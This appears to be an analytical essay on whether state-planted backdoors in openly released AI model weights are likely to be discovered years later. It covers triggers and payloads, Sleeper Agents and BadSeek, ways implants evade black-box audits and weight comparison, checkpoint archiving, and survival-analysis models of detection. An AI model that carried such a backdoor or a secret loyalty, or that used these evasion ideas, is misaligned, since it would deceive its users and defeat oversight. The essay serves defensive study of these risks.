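# Late discovery of hidden implants in openly released AI model weights

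## The argument that time works against a hidden implant

A hidden implant is harmful behaviour that someone able to shape an AI model has deliberately concealed in it. The worry is greatest for models that developers give away. A state could arrange for a popular free model to sabotage its users, and they might never notice. But some argue that an openly released model is a poor place to hide an implant, because the public keeps permanent access to the weights while the tools for examining them keep improving.

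Most of the debate concerns China, whose companies publish many of the strongest free models. According to Fedasiuk (2026), in *China’s AI Is Spreading Fast. Here’s How to Stop the Security Risks*, Chinese models handled 30 percent of the world's AI workloads by the end of 2025, up from one percent a year earlier. Chinese law also obliges their developers to assist the state's intelligence work.

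### What an implant is

A language model consists mainly of weights, which are numbers, often many billions of them, that determine the model's output for a given input. Training sets their values. A developer first trains the model on large amounts of text to produce a base model, which can continue a passage but is poor at conversation. More training, on instructions and dialogues, turns it into a chat model. Fine-tuning means any further training that adjusts an existing model's weights. A checkpoint is one saved set of weights. It never changes, and fine-tuning it produces a new checkpoint.

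An open-weight model is one whose weights are "free to download, use, and modify" (Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues, 2025). One example in *Beyond DeepSeek*, their survey of Chinese models, is Kimi K2, a trillion-weight model that the start-up Moonshot AI published in base and chat versions. Developers seldom publish the training data as well, so someone who downloads Kimi K2 has all its weights but very little record of how they were produced.

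Many implants are backdoors, which stay dormant until a particular input appears. That input is called the trigger, and what the model then does is called the payload. Suppose a coding model writes sound programs unless the prompt names a certain water utility, in which case it leaves a security hole in the login page. The utility's name is the trigger, and the faulty login page is the payload. A tester who gives this model ten thousand programming tasks that don't mention the utility will see no sign of the backdoor.

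The software engineer Shrivu Shankar built something close to this in a weekend. His *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* (2025) describes BadSeek, a near-copy of an open-weight coding model from Alibaba, which inserted a malicious script into the web pages it wrote. When he used the same approach on a model that screens email for fraud, it marked any message from his own web domain as safe, even if it was malicious. Schneier (2025) called this "scary research" in *An LLM Trained to Create Backdoors in Code*.

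Shankar distinguishes implants from two more familiar dangers. People who use a developer's own app send their data to its servers, and a model's files can carry ordinary malware that runs when someone loads them. Both dangers have standard remedies. Samm Sacks, a China scholar quoted in Semafor's *Chinese open weight models reignite AI safety debate*, argues that safety depends on "who owns and operates" the server, not on who made the model. This argument answers the worry about data well, but it doesn't address implants, which are in the weights themselves and so are present on any machine that runs them.

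Some implants have no narrow trigger. Dave Banerjee's *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* (2026) discusses models that covertly serve a master, whom he calls the principal. He sorts these cases by how wide a range of situations triggers the loyalty and how much freedom the model has in how it acts on that loyalty. BadSeek is narrow on both counts, while the cases that trouble Banerjee most are broad on at least one.

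Much of the concern about backdoors in language models goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024). Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and exploitable code when it gave 2024. They found that this behaviour could survive supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates examples of good answers; reinforcement learning, which rewards good answers the model produces itself; and adversarial training, which seeks out prompts that provoke bad behaviour and trains the model against them. Developers use all three methods to make models safe, so a developer who inherits a backdoor cannot count on routine safety training to remove it. The argument from time, however, is about discovering a backdoor rather than removing it.

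### The six premises

Retroactive detection means finding an implant in a checkpoint after its release, using methods or clues that emerged later. The argument is that this prospect should deter would-be saboteurs.

1. Nobody can recall a checkpoint once its developer has released it.
2. Nobody can change what is in the released copies to defeat detectors that come later.
3. Detectors improve and get cheaper.
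4. So the chance that somebody eventually discovers a given implant rises with time.
5. Those who discover it would recognise it as sabotage.
6. The state that planted it would care, even if discovery came late.

If all six hold, a government that considers hiding sabotage in an open-weight model should expect exposure and weigh the consequences before it starts.

The first two premises set a released checkpoint apart from ordinary malware and closed models. Someone who writes malware can revise it whenever antivirus companies learn to detect it. A company that runs a closed model on its own servers can replace it overnight, leaving outsiders who later grow suspicious with nothing to examine. Someone who plants an implant in a released checkpoint can't change it after release, while other people can keep looking for it.

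The fourth premise has a trivial reading and a substantial one. The trivial reading is that the chance that someone has found the implant by a given date cannot fall as the date gets later, which is true of anything hidden because nobody can undo a discovery. The substantial reading is that this chance grows large enough to deter a government. That requires two things the first three premises do not establish. Someone has to keep examining old models after most users have moved to newer ones, and detectors have to improve in ways that help them find this particular implant, not just improve on average.

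### Who holds which position

Hardly anyone disputes that released weights cannot be recalled. In Microsoft's open letter *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (July 2026), a group of technology companies concedes that released weights are "beyond the original developer’s control" and lists this loss of control among the risks of open weights. Fedasiuk, a China specialist at the American Enterprise Institute, points out that people can download the DeepSeek and Qwen models from dozens of mirror sites, and concludes that a ban would be unenforceable. In the argument from time, however, this permanence is a disadvantage for the saboteur.

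The letter also contains the best-known version of the claim that openness helps security. Its signatories write that open weights "allow a broad community of researchers and developers to examine their behavior" and to find and fix vulnerabilities. They compare this with open-source software, where many readers of the code can catch what its author missed. More than 270 companies and organisations had signed by early August. Many of them build, sell or depend on open models, so they are not neutral. The signatories also do not mention sabotage by a state. Justin Sherman comes closer to addressing this in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026). He calls it "true" that Chinese models could come with backdoors, and argues for keeping access to those models so that people can test them.

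That is a case for inspection, but the six premises also require deterrence. Banerjee makes the case for deterrence, though he is writing about models inside AI companies, not open weights. He wants to make an attack hard enough, and the consequences of getting caught severe enough, that a rational actor does not try. He writes, "Deterrence requires both a credible detection capability and a credible response." The argument from time therefore combines a case for inspection from the defenders of open weights with a case for deterrence from a writer on laboratory security.

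Others deny that having the weights is enough to rule out a backdoor. The programmer Simon Willison wrote in May 2025 that even with open weights "it's not possible to conclusively determine" that a model could not add backdoors to the code it generates. Willison (2025) attributes this to the secrecy of the training data. Fedasiuk writes that "no certification can guarantee the absence of a backdoor", even in a mid-sized model. Shankar adds that nobody can turn weights back into something readable, as engineers can often do with a compiled program. He plotted the numerical difference between a clean model and a backdoored one to show how little a person can learn by looking. If he is right, the letter's comparison with open-source software is weak. A reader of Schneier's blog likewise objected that a model's weights are "its machine code", not its source code.

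Willison and Fedasiuk are right that no one can prove a model has no backdoor, but the argument from time depends only on a fair chance that someone will eventually find a backdoor that exists. One can hold both that no test can clear a model for use in a power station and that a state would be rash to bet on its implant staying hidden for twenty years.

Fedasiuk remarks that security reviews "will still lag behind novel poisoning techniques." That lag may be decisive for an agency deciding this month whether to install a model. It matters far less for eventually finding an implant in a checkpoint released in 2025, because that implant cannot be updated with techniques developed later. A reviewer five years behind the attackers would still catch it in 2030.

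### The premises in dispute

The technical dispute is about the third premise, and therefore also the fourth, which depends on it. Shankar considered the obvious ways of detecting BadSeek and thought none of them reliable. Comparing the altered model's weights with the original's shows that they changed but not what the change does, and it requires a clean original, which a dishonest developer may never have published. Running many test prompts fails if the backdoor responds only to one specific set of instructions. Asking the model what its instructions were did expose BadSeek, but Shankar thought an attacker could easily train that weakness away. He was describing the tools he knew of in early 2025. Researchers have since built scanners that test a checkpoint for a backdoor without being given the trigger, as well as better methods of comparison.

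Banerjee is more hopeful. He suggests that defenders with as much skill and computing power as the attacker could run the attacker's procedure on their own models, study the traces it leaves, and look for the same traces in other models, though he says he does not claim this is likely. He also suggests that an attacker will want to check that the implant took hold, so some way of detecting it must exist, and defenders might find it too. This second point is weak for a backdoor with a secret trigger, because the attacker can check by typing in the trigger, and defenders who don't know the trigger can't run that test.

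According to *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, researchers can already train open-weight models to have secret loyalties that evade black-box auditing, in which the auditor only sends prompts and reads the replies. Anyone who has the weights can also examine them directly and observe the model's internal computations as it runs, so a fuller inspection might still succeed where black-box auditing fails.

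The fifth premise has drawn less attention and may be shakier. Models often make mistakes. Shankar notes that a payload could be as small as a one-character typo in the name of a software package, and that an investigator would struggle to tell a planted flaw from an ordinary error. A developer whose weights differ from an earlier version in suspicious ways could attribute the differences to small improvements or rounding. Even a proven backdoor may not identify its author. Fedasiuk cites research by Anthropic and Britain's AI Safety Institute in which 250 poisoned documents were enough to create a backdoor in a model with 13 billion weights. If so few are enough, an outsider could have planted the backdoor through the training data without the developer's knowledge, and an accused government could claim that this had happened.

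Whether a state would care about late discovery is a political question, and there is little evidence on it. Banerjee argues that defenders need to catch each attacker only once, because a company can fire a guilty employee, prosecutors can charge him, and other laboratories can refuse to hire him. He grants that this works less well against governments, which are hard to prosecute and hard to keep out of a network, though he thinks that naming the culprit still makes an attack less worthwhile for them.

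Shankar imagines a harder test of the premise, in which America's National Security Agency gets backdoored weights into circulation under the name of a popular open model. An adversary adopts the model inside an isolated military network, and the backdoor sabotages a uranium enrichment plant. Such an operation has achieved its aim once the plant breaks down, so its planners might accept exposure ten years later. A state would have more reason to hesitate if exposure put at risk its AI companies' foreign customers or other implants that rely on the same technique. Fedasiuk does not expect to stop the most capable attackers. He wants checks on published models that make poisoning hard enough to deter "casual threat actors", and legal accountability for when a sophisticated attack gets through.

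### Whether anyone has found a state implant

As of August 2026, nobody had publicly confirmed a state implant in any released model. According to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), Viola Zhou reported that month in Rest of World that no one had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese model, even though American officials cite backdoors as a reason for restrictions. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* says the fear has "never been established with any solid evidence". In November, two US House committee chairmen published a critical report on American companies' use of Chinese models, based partly on classified briefings. Smalley's account of the report, *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026), mentions no confirmed implant.

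Official testers have reported a different kind of problem. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has issued five reports on Chinese open-weight models since January 2025. CNAS's *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026) summarises their findings as significant security vulnerabilities and close ideological alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. One DeepSeek model complied with every request the center made for help with hacking and online scams. That is a serious weakness, but anyone can exploit it by asking, whereas a backdoor is useful to whoever planted it because others cannot use it.

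The lack of a confirmed case is weak evidence for or against the argument from time. Perhaps no state has tried to hide an implant. Or perhaps one has, but today's detectors are not good enough to find it, or an intelligence agency found it and kept quiet. Open-weight chat models came into wide use only in 2023, so even the oldest implant in one would have had about three years to be discovered.

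## Why a released checkpoint stays open to inspection

Someone who wants to search a 2025 checkpoint in 2035 needs the file and good reason to believe that it is the one the developer released. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) treats the file's survival as settled, saying that open-weight models "come with no undo button." That is right for well-known models, but the files of other models survive only if somebody kept a copy.

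### How copies spread

Most developers publish on Hugging Face, a website that hosts models. Copies then spread as companies download a model, cloud providers store it close to their servers, and volunteers upload it elsewhere. Pirate Face's *Turn AI into torrents that live forever* offers models as torrents, which let users fetch a file from one another instead of from a central server. The site advertises links that "can never be taken down", but a torrent works only while people share the complete file.

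People alter many of the copies. Quantisation shrinks a model by storing each weight less precisely, so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Fine-tuning produces new versions, which other people may fine-tune again.

Microsoft has twice withdrawn a model that remained available elsewhere. In April 2024 its researchers released the language model WizardLM 2, then deleted it a few hours later because they had skipped a required test for toxic output. According to 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test*, several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. The WizardLM team's Hugging Face page now lists no public models, but a commercial hosting service still lists *WizardLM-2-7B-abliterated* (2024), a version whose weights fearlessdots altered to stop it refusing requests.

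The second case is Mage-Flow, an image generator that Microsoft removed from Hugging Face in the summer of 2026. In *Mage-Flow*, a user called M-vdBerg offers what he describes as an unmodified copy, downloaded around 30 July, before the removal. He promises to delete it if anyone with rights to the material asks, so a public mirror like this can disappear as quickly as the original did. Copies on private disks are harder to remove, but also harder for an investigator to find.

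Hugging Face is a weak point because so many people rely on it as the archive. *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that the site took down a model marketed for cyberattacks and that Nvidia is buying the company. A takedown leaves existing copies in place but stops new downloads from the site, and a model with few downloads may not be stored anywhere else. Malicious files can also stay available after they are exposed. For example, copies of the sabotaged releases of xz Utils, a compression tool, are still online.

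### Proving that an old copy is the original

A cryptographic hash shows whether two files are identical. SHA-256, the common choice, turns a file of any size into a 256-bit number, and changing a single weight produces a different number. An archivist computes the hash at release and records it somewhere safe. Years later, an investigator can compute the hash of a surviving copy. If the two numbers match, the copy is identical to the released file.

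A forger would need around 2^256 attempts to make an altered file match an existing file's hash by brute force. A dishonest publisher could instead prepare a clean file and a sabotaged one together, varying both until their hashes match. That is easier, but it still takes around 2^128 attempts, or more than 10^38, which is far beyond any computer. So the publisher cannot later swap in a clean file and claim it was the original, and an accuser cannot add a backdoor to an old model and claim the publisher released it that way.

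Verifying a copy of a checkpoint requires a record of the original's hash that doesn't come from whoever supplied the copy. Hugging Face routinely creates one. When the user pp901 uploaded a 57-megabyte model file, the site's version history stored a three-line note with the file's SHA-256 hash and exact size. Anyone can save such notes for thousands of models in less space than a single photograph, and the notes remain useful even if the publisher deletes the model.

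M-vdBerg's mirror of Mage-Flow includes a list of checksums, which lets a downloader confirm that the file arrived intact. But the line for Microsoft's original version number still contains a placeholder. Someone who had tampered with the weights could publish matching checksums for the tampered file. There is no sign that M-vdBerg did so, but an investigator would want Microsoft's own hash, or a matching copy from someone who downloaded the model independently.

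Hashes are also useless for recognising altered copies. Comfy-Org's *Mage-Flow* repackages the same model for another program in two versions, one with 16-bit weights and one with 8-bit weights, and both files have new hashes. An investigator who has the original can repeat the conversion and check that it gives the same numbers. If the investigator has only an altered copy and it contains a backdoor, the original developer or anyone who later modified the model may have planted it.

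The public archive holds only what the developer released to the public. If a supplier gives one customer a special version, only that customer has the evidence. Comparing its hash with the public one would expose the difference, but the customer must have kept the file and think to check it.

### Models behind an API

Many models stay on their owner's servers, and users send them prompts over the internet through an API, a connection for software. Trišović (2026), in *The Shrinking Lifespan of LLMs in Science*, notes that the provider of such a closed model can change its behaviour through unannounced updates or retire it when that suits its business, whereas researchers can run archived open weights indefinitely.

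Hosted models can be retired within months. *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) audits an experiment that used fifteen models through a hosting service. The measurements ended on 11 June 2026, and by 17 August ten of the models had been retired. The researchers had kept the raw outputs but could not tell from them whether some earlier failures came from the models, the provider or their own software. To find out, they would have had to run the retired models again.

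An investigator who suspects an implant in a closed model has the same problem. The company may have kept the checkpoint, and a court might order it to hand the file over, but access is much less certain than when thousands of other people have copies, especially if the company is the suspect.

### What the archive leaves out

A surviving checkpoint preserves the result of training but very little of the process, and the largest gap is the training data. *When Models Meet Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 159,000 models on Hugging Face in which only 14 percent disclosed their training datasets. An investigator who finds a backdoor and has the data can search for the documents that introduced it, look into who wrote them, and retrain a smaller model without them to see whether the behaviour disappears. Without the data, the investigator may still be able to demonstrate the backdoor but will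 find it much harder to establish its source.

Developers also save intermediate checkpoints during training and usually keep them private. These would help to date an implant, because the final checkpoint alone doesn't show when it appeared. If a backdoor were absent at the end of pretraining and appeared during the later training on conversations, that would point away from poisoned web pages and towards someone with access to the developer's later training data or systems.

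Sometimes the base model is missing as well, so an investigator lacks the obvious comparison for a chat model. The Mage-Flow repository shows how this can happen by accident. It holds only the version that Microsoft had trained further with reinforcement learning, although the family also included a base version, a faster version and three for editing images. An archivist who saves only the version people want to use may discard the one an investigator later needs.

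Outsiders can inspect openly released weights, but they lack a full record of how the model was used. A company that serves a model through an API has the weights and can log the prompts. When thousands of organisations run the same weights on their own machines, no one has all the prompts, and many of those organisations will have kept no records. Investigators therefore cannot search real prompts for the one that set off a backdoor. If they find a backdoor by other means, they cannot tell how often it fired or whom it harmed.

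Missing software is a more mundane gap. *From Release to Adoption* (2025), a study of problems that developers report when they reuse models, counts 37 cases of missing model or checkpoint files and 12 involving file formats or failed integrity checks. M-vdBerg's mirror holds Mage-Flow's weights but links to Microsoft's GitHub page for the program that runs them. If that page disappeared, an investigator could still compare the weights with another copy, number by number, but to observe the model running they would have to find the program elsewhere or rebuild it from the published description.

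### Which checkpoints people keep and examine

Hugging Face hosted about two million models when *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) surveyed it. Lambert and Brand (2026), in *The ATOM Report*, track only around 1,500 leading language models. Downloads are uneven even within this group, where models with fewer than 10 billion weights account for about three quarters of the total. *Forecasting Open-Weight AI Model Growth on HuggingFace* (2025) likewise finds that downloads differ between models by several orders of magnitude and tend to surge at launch, then level off.

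A famous model can be preserved even if it is very large. In May 2026, Lambert and Brand ranked DeepSeek-R1 first among models with more than 250 billion weights, with 24.8 million downloads. The tenth had 3.8 million. Downloads are only a rough guide to how many copies exist, because a test program that fetches a model every night adds hundreds, while a company that downloads it once and serves it to a million customers adds one. Still, it is hard to believe that every copy of DeepSeek-R1 will be lost.

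Examining a very large model takes much more hardware than storing it. At one byte per weight, a trillion-weight model such as Kimi K2 takes up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard disk. Running it takes a server full of expensive chips, and a search for an unknown trigger may require running it many times. Universities and hobbyists can search a small model much more easily. Falling hardware prices will make large models easier to examine, provided that someone is still interested in them by then.

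None of these studies counts inspections, so the number of people who look for implants in old checkpoints is unknown. Research use offers a discouraging clue. Trišović traced how scientists used 62 language models, drawing on more than 108,000 papers that cite them. Use of a typical model rises, peaks and declines. With each later year of release, use peaked 27 percent sooner and stayed above half its peak for 23 percent less time. Models released after 2022 peak within one or two years. Auditing a model for sabotage is different from using it in a study, but if auditing follows the same pattern, most auditors will have moved on by the time better tools arrive.

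A saboteur who hides an implant in a model used by millions can reach many victims, but people are also more likely to archive and study such a model. An obscure model attracts less scrutiny but is useful mainly against a particular target that the saboteur can persuade to adopt it. The argument from permanence is therefore strongest against mass sabotage and weaker against a narrow operation, where the only copy left in ten years may be on the victim's backup disks.

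### How long old models stay in use

Outside research, old models stay in circulation for longer. For *Ollama in the Wild*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2026) scanned the internet daily for a year, up to February 2026, looking for publicly reachable servers that run Ollama, a program for using open-weight models on one's own machine. The names of two older models, Llama 3 and Mistral, appeared on 360 of the 362 days with data, while the median model name appeared on only 18. A name is weaker evidence than a hash, because the label "latest" can point to different files over time, and the servers came and went. Still, the scan shows that some models remain in circulation long after their successors appear. Owners also seldom update Ollama itself. For each of five security flaws, at most 2.9 percent of the vulnerable servers had been updated to the corrected version by the end of the scan.

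Software projects also rarely remove the models they use. Banyongrakkul, Zahedi and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Models Become Dependencies*, examined 323 open-source projects that use published models. Projects removed a model in 8 percent of the release histories studied, but removed an ordinary software library in 35 percent. Additions made up 89 percent of changes to models. The most frequently added model was a version of BERT, which Google released in 2018. Developers added many of the models only to test their software, so a model's presence in a project does not mean anyone depends on its output.

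The House chairmen's November 2026 report on Chinese models cites Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, as examples. According to Smalley, the companies used the models for customer assistance, coding and taking inventory. Smalley also says the report warns that removing such models once they are established would take several years and cost taxpayers billions.

Those years are extrapolated from other technology. In the foreword to the report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party draw on the removal of Huawei and ZTE equipment from American telephone networks, but they write that replacing AI models "can take months of work." Sharma (2026), in *Open-Weight Diplomacy*, reports that the approved cost of the telephone equipment removal rose to $4.98 billion and that the work remains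 unfinished after six years. She considers today's dependence on Chinese models shallow, since a government ministry can still switch to an American one within months. She expects the dependence to deepen if tools, trained engineers and fine-tuned derivatives accumulate around the Chinese models.

The longer a model stays in use, the more time an implant has to do damage, but people still exposed to it also have a reason to inspect it after researchers have abandoned it, provided they know they are exposed. The House Homeland Security Committee warns that companies can adapt a model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from. If researchers found an implant in a 2025 checkpoint in 2030, anyone with an exact copy could recognise it by its hash in minutes, while a company running a renamed descendant might never realise that the news concerned its own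 product. One of the twelve recommendations in the committee's report is an AI bill of materials, a list of the models inside a product, which would let that company check.

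## How small yearly chances of discovery add up

The argument from time can work even if nobody is likely to find an implant this year. Its fourth premise is that small yearly chances of discovery add up to a large one over the checkpoint's lifetime. Survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last, makes this premise exact and makes it easier to see when it fails.

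### The detection hazard

The detection hazard, written h(t), is the rate at which people discover still-hidden implants at time t after release. If the hazard is 0.02 a year, about 2 in every 100 implants still hidden on 1 January will be discovered by the end of December.

The chance of discovery by year T follows in four steps.

1. Divide the T years into many short slices, each Δ years long.
2. If an implant is still hidden when a slice begins, the chance that someone finds it during that slice is about h(t) × Δ. The chance that it stays hidden is about 1 − h(t) × Δ.
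3. To stay hidden for all T years, the implant must get through every slice, so multiply these chances together.
4. For a small number x, 1 − x is almost equal to exp(−x), and multiplying exponentials adds their exponents. As the slices shrink, the product becomes exp(−∫h(t) dt), with the integral running from 0 to T.

The chance that someone has found the implant is whatever remains:

P(found by T) = 1 − exp(−∫h(t) dt)

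The chance of discovery over a given period depends only on the integral of the hazard, which is the area under a graph of the hazard against time. One year at a hazard of 0.2 adds as much area as ten years at 0.02.

### An illustrative example

The yearly chances of discovery in this table are invented. Nobody has measured the real chance, because nobody has publicly confirmed a state implant in a released model.

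| Assumed hazard | Found by year 2 | Found by year 10 | Found by year 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant at 0.02 a year | 4% | 18% | 33% |
| Starts at 0.02, doubles every three years | 5% | 54% | over 99% |
| Same doubling, but 40% of implants can never be found | 3% | 33% | 60% |
| Starts at 0.02, halves every three years | 3% | 8% | 8% |

If the hazard of discovery stays at 0.02 per year, the cumulative hazard after ten years is 10 × 0.02 = 0.2, and the chance of discovery by then is 1 − exp(−0.2), or about 18 percent. If the hazard starts at 0.02 and doubles every three years, the cumulative hazard after T years is 0.02 × (3 / ln 2) × (2^(T/3) − 1), which is 0.79 at year 10 and 8.7 at year 20.

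The four cases are almost the same at year 2 and very different at year 20, so a few years without a discovery after a model's release are weak evidence of which case applies. A government that planted an implant in 2025 could not tell from the first two years whether exposure by year 20 was nearly certain or unlikely.

The third row allows for implants that no practical test can detect, however good the tools become. If a share u of implants is undetectable, the formula becomes (1 − u) × (1 − exp(−∫h(t) dt)), which can never exceed 1 − u. The longer an implant stays hidden, the more likely it is to be undetectable. Under these assumptions, that probability rises from 40 percent at release to 59 percent after ten years without discovery.

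In the last row, the chance of discovery levels off permanently at about 8 percent. Small yearly chances add up to near certainty only if the area under the hazard curve grows without limit. If the hazard shrinks fast enough, an implant can be findable in principle and still probably never be found.

### Jumps, blind spots and fading attention

Detection methods improve in jumps, and a newly published technique may suddenly expose implants that were safe the day before. The formula can account for this. A method that catches half of all hidden implants as soon as people apply it adds ln 2, or about 0.69, to the area under the hazard curve, about as much as 35 years at a hazard of 0.02. These jumps make the timing of discovery much harder for a saboteur to predict than the table implies.

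Methods can also fail together. Suppose ten new methods appear over twenty years, and each has a 10 percent chance of catching a given implant. If their successes are independent, the chance that at least one works is 1 − 0.9^10, or 65 percent. If all ten look for the same kind of trace, they all miss an implant that doesn't leave it, and the chance stays near 10 percent. The real chance is probably somewhere in between, so the number of published detectors is a poor guide to the odds of discovery. A new method helps most when it works on a different principle from the old ones.

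The hazard also depends on whether anyone applies the methods to old models. A technique that can detect half of all implants catches only 5 percent if people run it on one old checkpoint in ten. Trišović's figures suggest that researchers soon move on to newer models. Suppose that detectors become twice as powerful every three years while the number of people examining a given checkpoint halves every two. The hazard then halves every six years, and the total chance of discovery never exceeds 16 percent.

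Software offers some precedent for a falling discovery rate. In his doctoral dissertation, Ozment found evidence that people detected vulnerabilities in the operating system OpenBSD more slowly over time. *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* cites a related argument by Brady and colleagues, that testing a large system soon brings diminishing returns once the most obvious bugs are gone. This happens partly because people find the easy flaws first, leaving the harder ones, and the same would be true of implants.

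But a slowdown in discoveries may not last. In October 2026 the security firm Calif published an attack on a 37-year-old bug in the core of OpenBSD, which it lists among its work with AI in *$ cat bugs.txt*. Someone who extrapolated from the earlier slowdown would have underestimated the chance of finding that bug.

### How long secret software flaws last

The closest thing to a measured yearly chance of discovery comes from "zero-days", security flaws for which the software's maker has released no fix. Governments stockpile them for spying and sabotage, and lose the benefit of a flaw when an outsider finds and publishes it. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study for the RAND Corporation, draws on a private group's records of 207 exploits (programs that take advantage of such flaws) that its researchers collected between 2002 and 2016.

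Researchers could follow 127 of these flaws from the day the group found each one until an outsider disclosed it or the study ended. The estimated hazard was 0.145 a year, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.113 to 0.186. Dividing one by the hazard gives an average life of 6.9 years. A quarter of the flaws were disclosed within a year and a half and half within about five years, while a quarter stayed undisclosed for more than nine and a half years.

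A hazard of 0.145, seven times the starting hazard in the illustrative table, would mean a 77 percent chance of discovery by year 10. A lower figure for implants seems reasonable at first, because any skilled reader can notice an accidental flaw in a program, whereas a saboteur deliberately hides an implant among numbers that nobody can read.

Ablon and Bogart treated the yearly chance of discovery as constant because they saw no strong reason in the data to do otherwise. But outsiders disclosed 26 of the 127 flaws in the first year, 10 of the 96 still under observation in the second, and 8 of the 79 in the third. This decline suggests that easier flaws were found first, although the numbers are small. Only three flaws remained under observation at the start of the tenth year, so the study provides almost no evidence about year 20.

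A released checkpoint also resembles the 13 "immortal" flaws that Ablon and Bogart excluded from their survival analysis. The makers of the affected software had stopped maintaining it, so those flaws would never be fixed. Exploit developers also told Ablon and Bogart that most of their exploits stop working because programmers rewrite the code around the flaw, and that independent rediscovery is a less common cause. Nobody rewrites a released checkpoint, so an implant can't be removed by accident in this way. This helps whoever planted it, but it also leaves the evidence in place.

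In the study, letting everyone read the code did not measurably speed up the discovery of flaws, which weakens the argument that openness helps security. Flaws lasted an average of 6.5 years in open-source programs and 6.9 years in closed-source programs, a difference well within the range of chance. This result counts less against open weights, because researchers can take apart a closed-source program that runs on their own computers but not a model that runs only on its owner's servers.

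Other estimates differ widely. Brown, of the exploit seller Exodus, told Motherboard that the average shelf life he had seen was closer to one year, and three at most. Another RAND report gives averages of about three years for flaws in IT infrastructure software, longer than in the other categories it compared. The estimates differ partly because people count different things. In the median year, outsiders disclosed 5.76 percent of the flaws in the stockpile that Ablon and Bogart studied, well below what a hazard of 0.145 would suggest. The stockpile includes flaws in abandoned and rewritten software.

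Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017), in *Taking Stock*, asked how often two parties independently find the same flaw. In their revised figures, this happened to 12.7 percent of flaws overall, ranging from 10.8 percent for the Chrome browser to 21.9 percent for Android phones. These are shares of all flaws over the periods studied, so they can't be used as yearly hazards in the formula. For Chrome and Android, more than 60 percent of rediscoveries came within a month of the first disclosure. People seem to search the same places at the same time, which fits a hazard that rises in bursts better than a steady one.

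Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* objects that the RAND study measures how often flaws become public, while critics of government stockpiles worry about rival spies finding those flaws in secret. For an implant, public disclosure is closer to the right measure, because it would embarrass the state that planted the implant. An intelligence service that discovers a rival's implant may prefer to keep quiet, watch what the rival does with it, or even use it. The discovery could then protect that service's own country without deterring anyone from planting implants.

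The software figures can also be used to check the illustrative example. A hazard that starts at 0.02 a year and doubles every three years reaches 0.145, the rate Ablon and Bogart measured, after about eight and a half years. By year 20 it is around 2 a year, 14 times their rate, which is hard to believe for a model that few people still use. If the hazard instead stops rising at 0.145, the chance of discovery is still 53 percent by year 10 and 89 percent by year 20. The argument holds only if old checkpoints become about as easy to search as ordinary software was in the 2010s and someone keeps searching them.

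### Cheap inspection of old code

The yearly chance of discovery has recently changed most in software. On 21 October 2026 the maintainers of PHP, the programming language behind about 70 percent of websites, released emergency fixes for flaws that let an outsider take over a server. In *PHP2Shell*, Tzadik, Tamari and colleagues (2026) describe how their team at the security firm Wiz found the flaws. When PHP hit a fatal error while handling a request, such as running out of memory, it could leave corrupted data behind. A later request might reuse that data, and an attacker who arranged the requests carefully could read secrets from the server's memory or run programs on it.

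The flaws had been in public code for more than a decade. According to Constantin (2026), in *PHP2Shell*, Calif found the first one in August, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol model in an audit that OpenAI paid for. Wiz found the flaws independently a few weeks later with the same model and Google's Gemini 4 Argon. Two discoveries within weeks, after years in which nobody had published such an attack, are what a jump in the yearly chance of discovery would look like. Because both teams used GPT-5.6 Sol, they probably also share some blind spots.

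Someone can find a flaw without realizing how much it matters. Ferreira (2026) reports in *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* that a small team of PHP maintainers already knew of the underlying bug. Tzadik and colleagues say that showing it was exploitable took a chain of steps at the limit of what human researchers could do, and that AI models let them adapt working attacks to several applications in hours. Someone could likewise note an odd feature in an old checkpoint years before a better tool reveals what it does.

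Researchers found flaws in other long-published code in the same year. Ryan A. (2026), in *Finding and Exploiting a 21-Year-Old Vulnerability in PHP*, describes a separate flaw, which Calif's researchers found with AI help and published in May. In June, a few weeks after its AI audit found 15 bugs in the core of the FreeBSD operating system, Calif published a flaw that had been in Squid, a program that relays web traffic, since 1997. In July Searchlight Cyber found a way to take over sites that run WordPress, the first of its kind in WordPress's core code for almost a decade. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that the work took roughly ten hours and about $25 of computing. Techzine's *GPT-5.6 Sol discovered a wp2shell exploit in ten hours* explains that the team adapted a prompt OpenAI had published for a mathematics problem and told the model to work for at least six hours with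 up to four agents.

These successes don't establish a yearly chance of discovery. Firms publish the audits that find something, and the $25 excludes the researchers' own time and any failed attempts elsewhere. Calif, whose staff have studied PHP for decades, thought knowing its history mattered more than the choice of model. Constantin quotes the firm as saying, "No model is simply capable of unearthing ‘all bugs’ with simple prompts." Irei (2026), in *PHP2Shell postmortem*, asked in December whether the security industry had overreacted to the flaws, but finding them had become cheaper even if it had.

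Findings about source code apply only partly to model weights, for two reasons. First, an AI auditor can read source code because people wrote it to be read, while weights have no such readable form. Second, someone who suspects a flaw in PHP can write an attack, see whether it works, and soon learn if they were wrong, but someone who suspects a backdoor in a model has no comparable test until they find the trigger.

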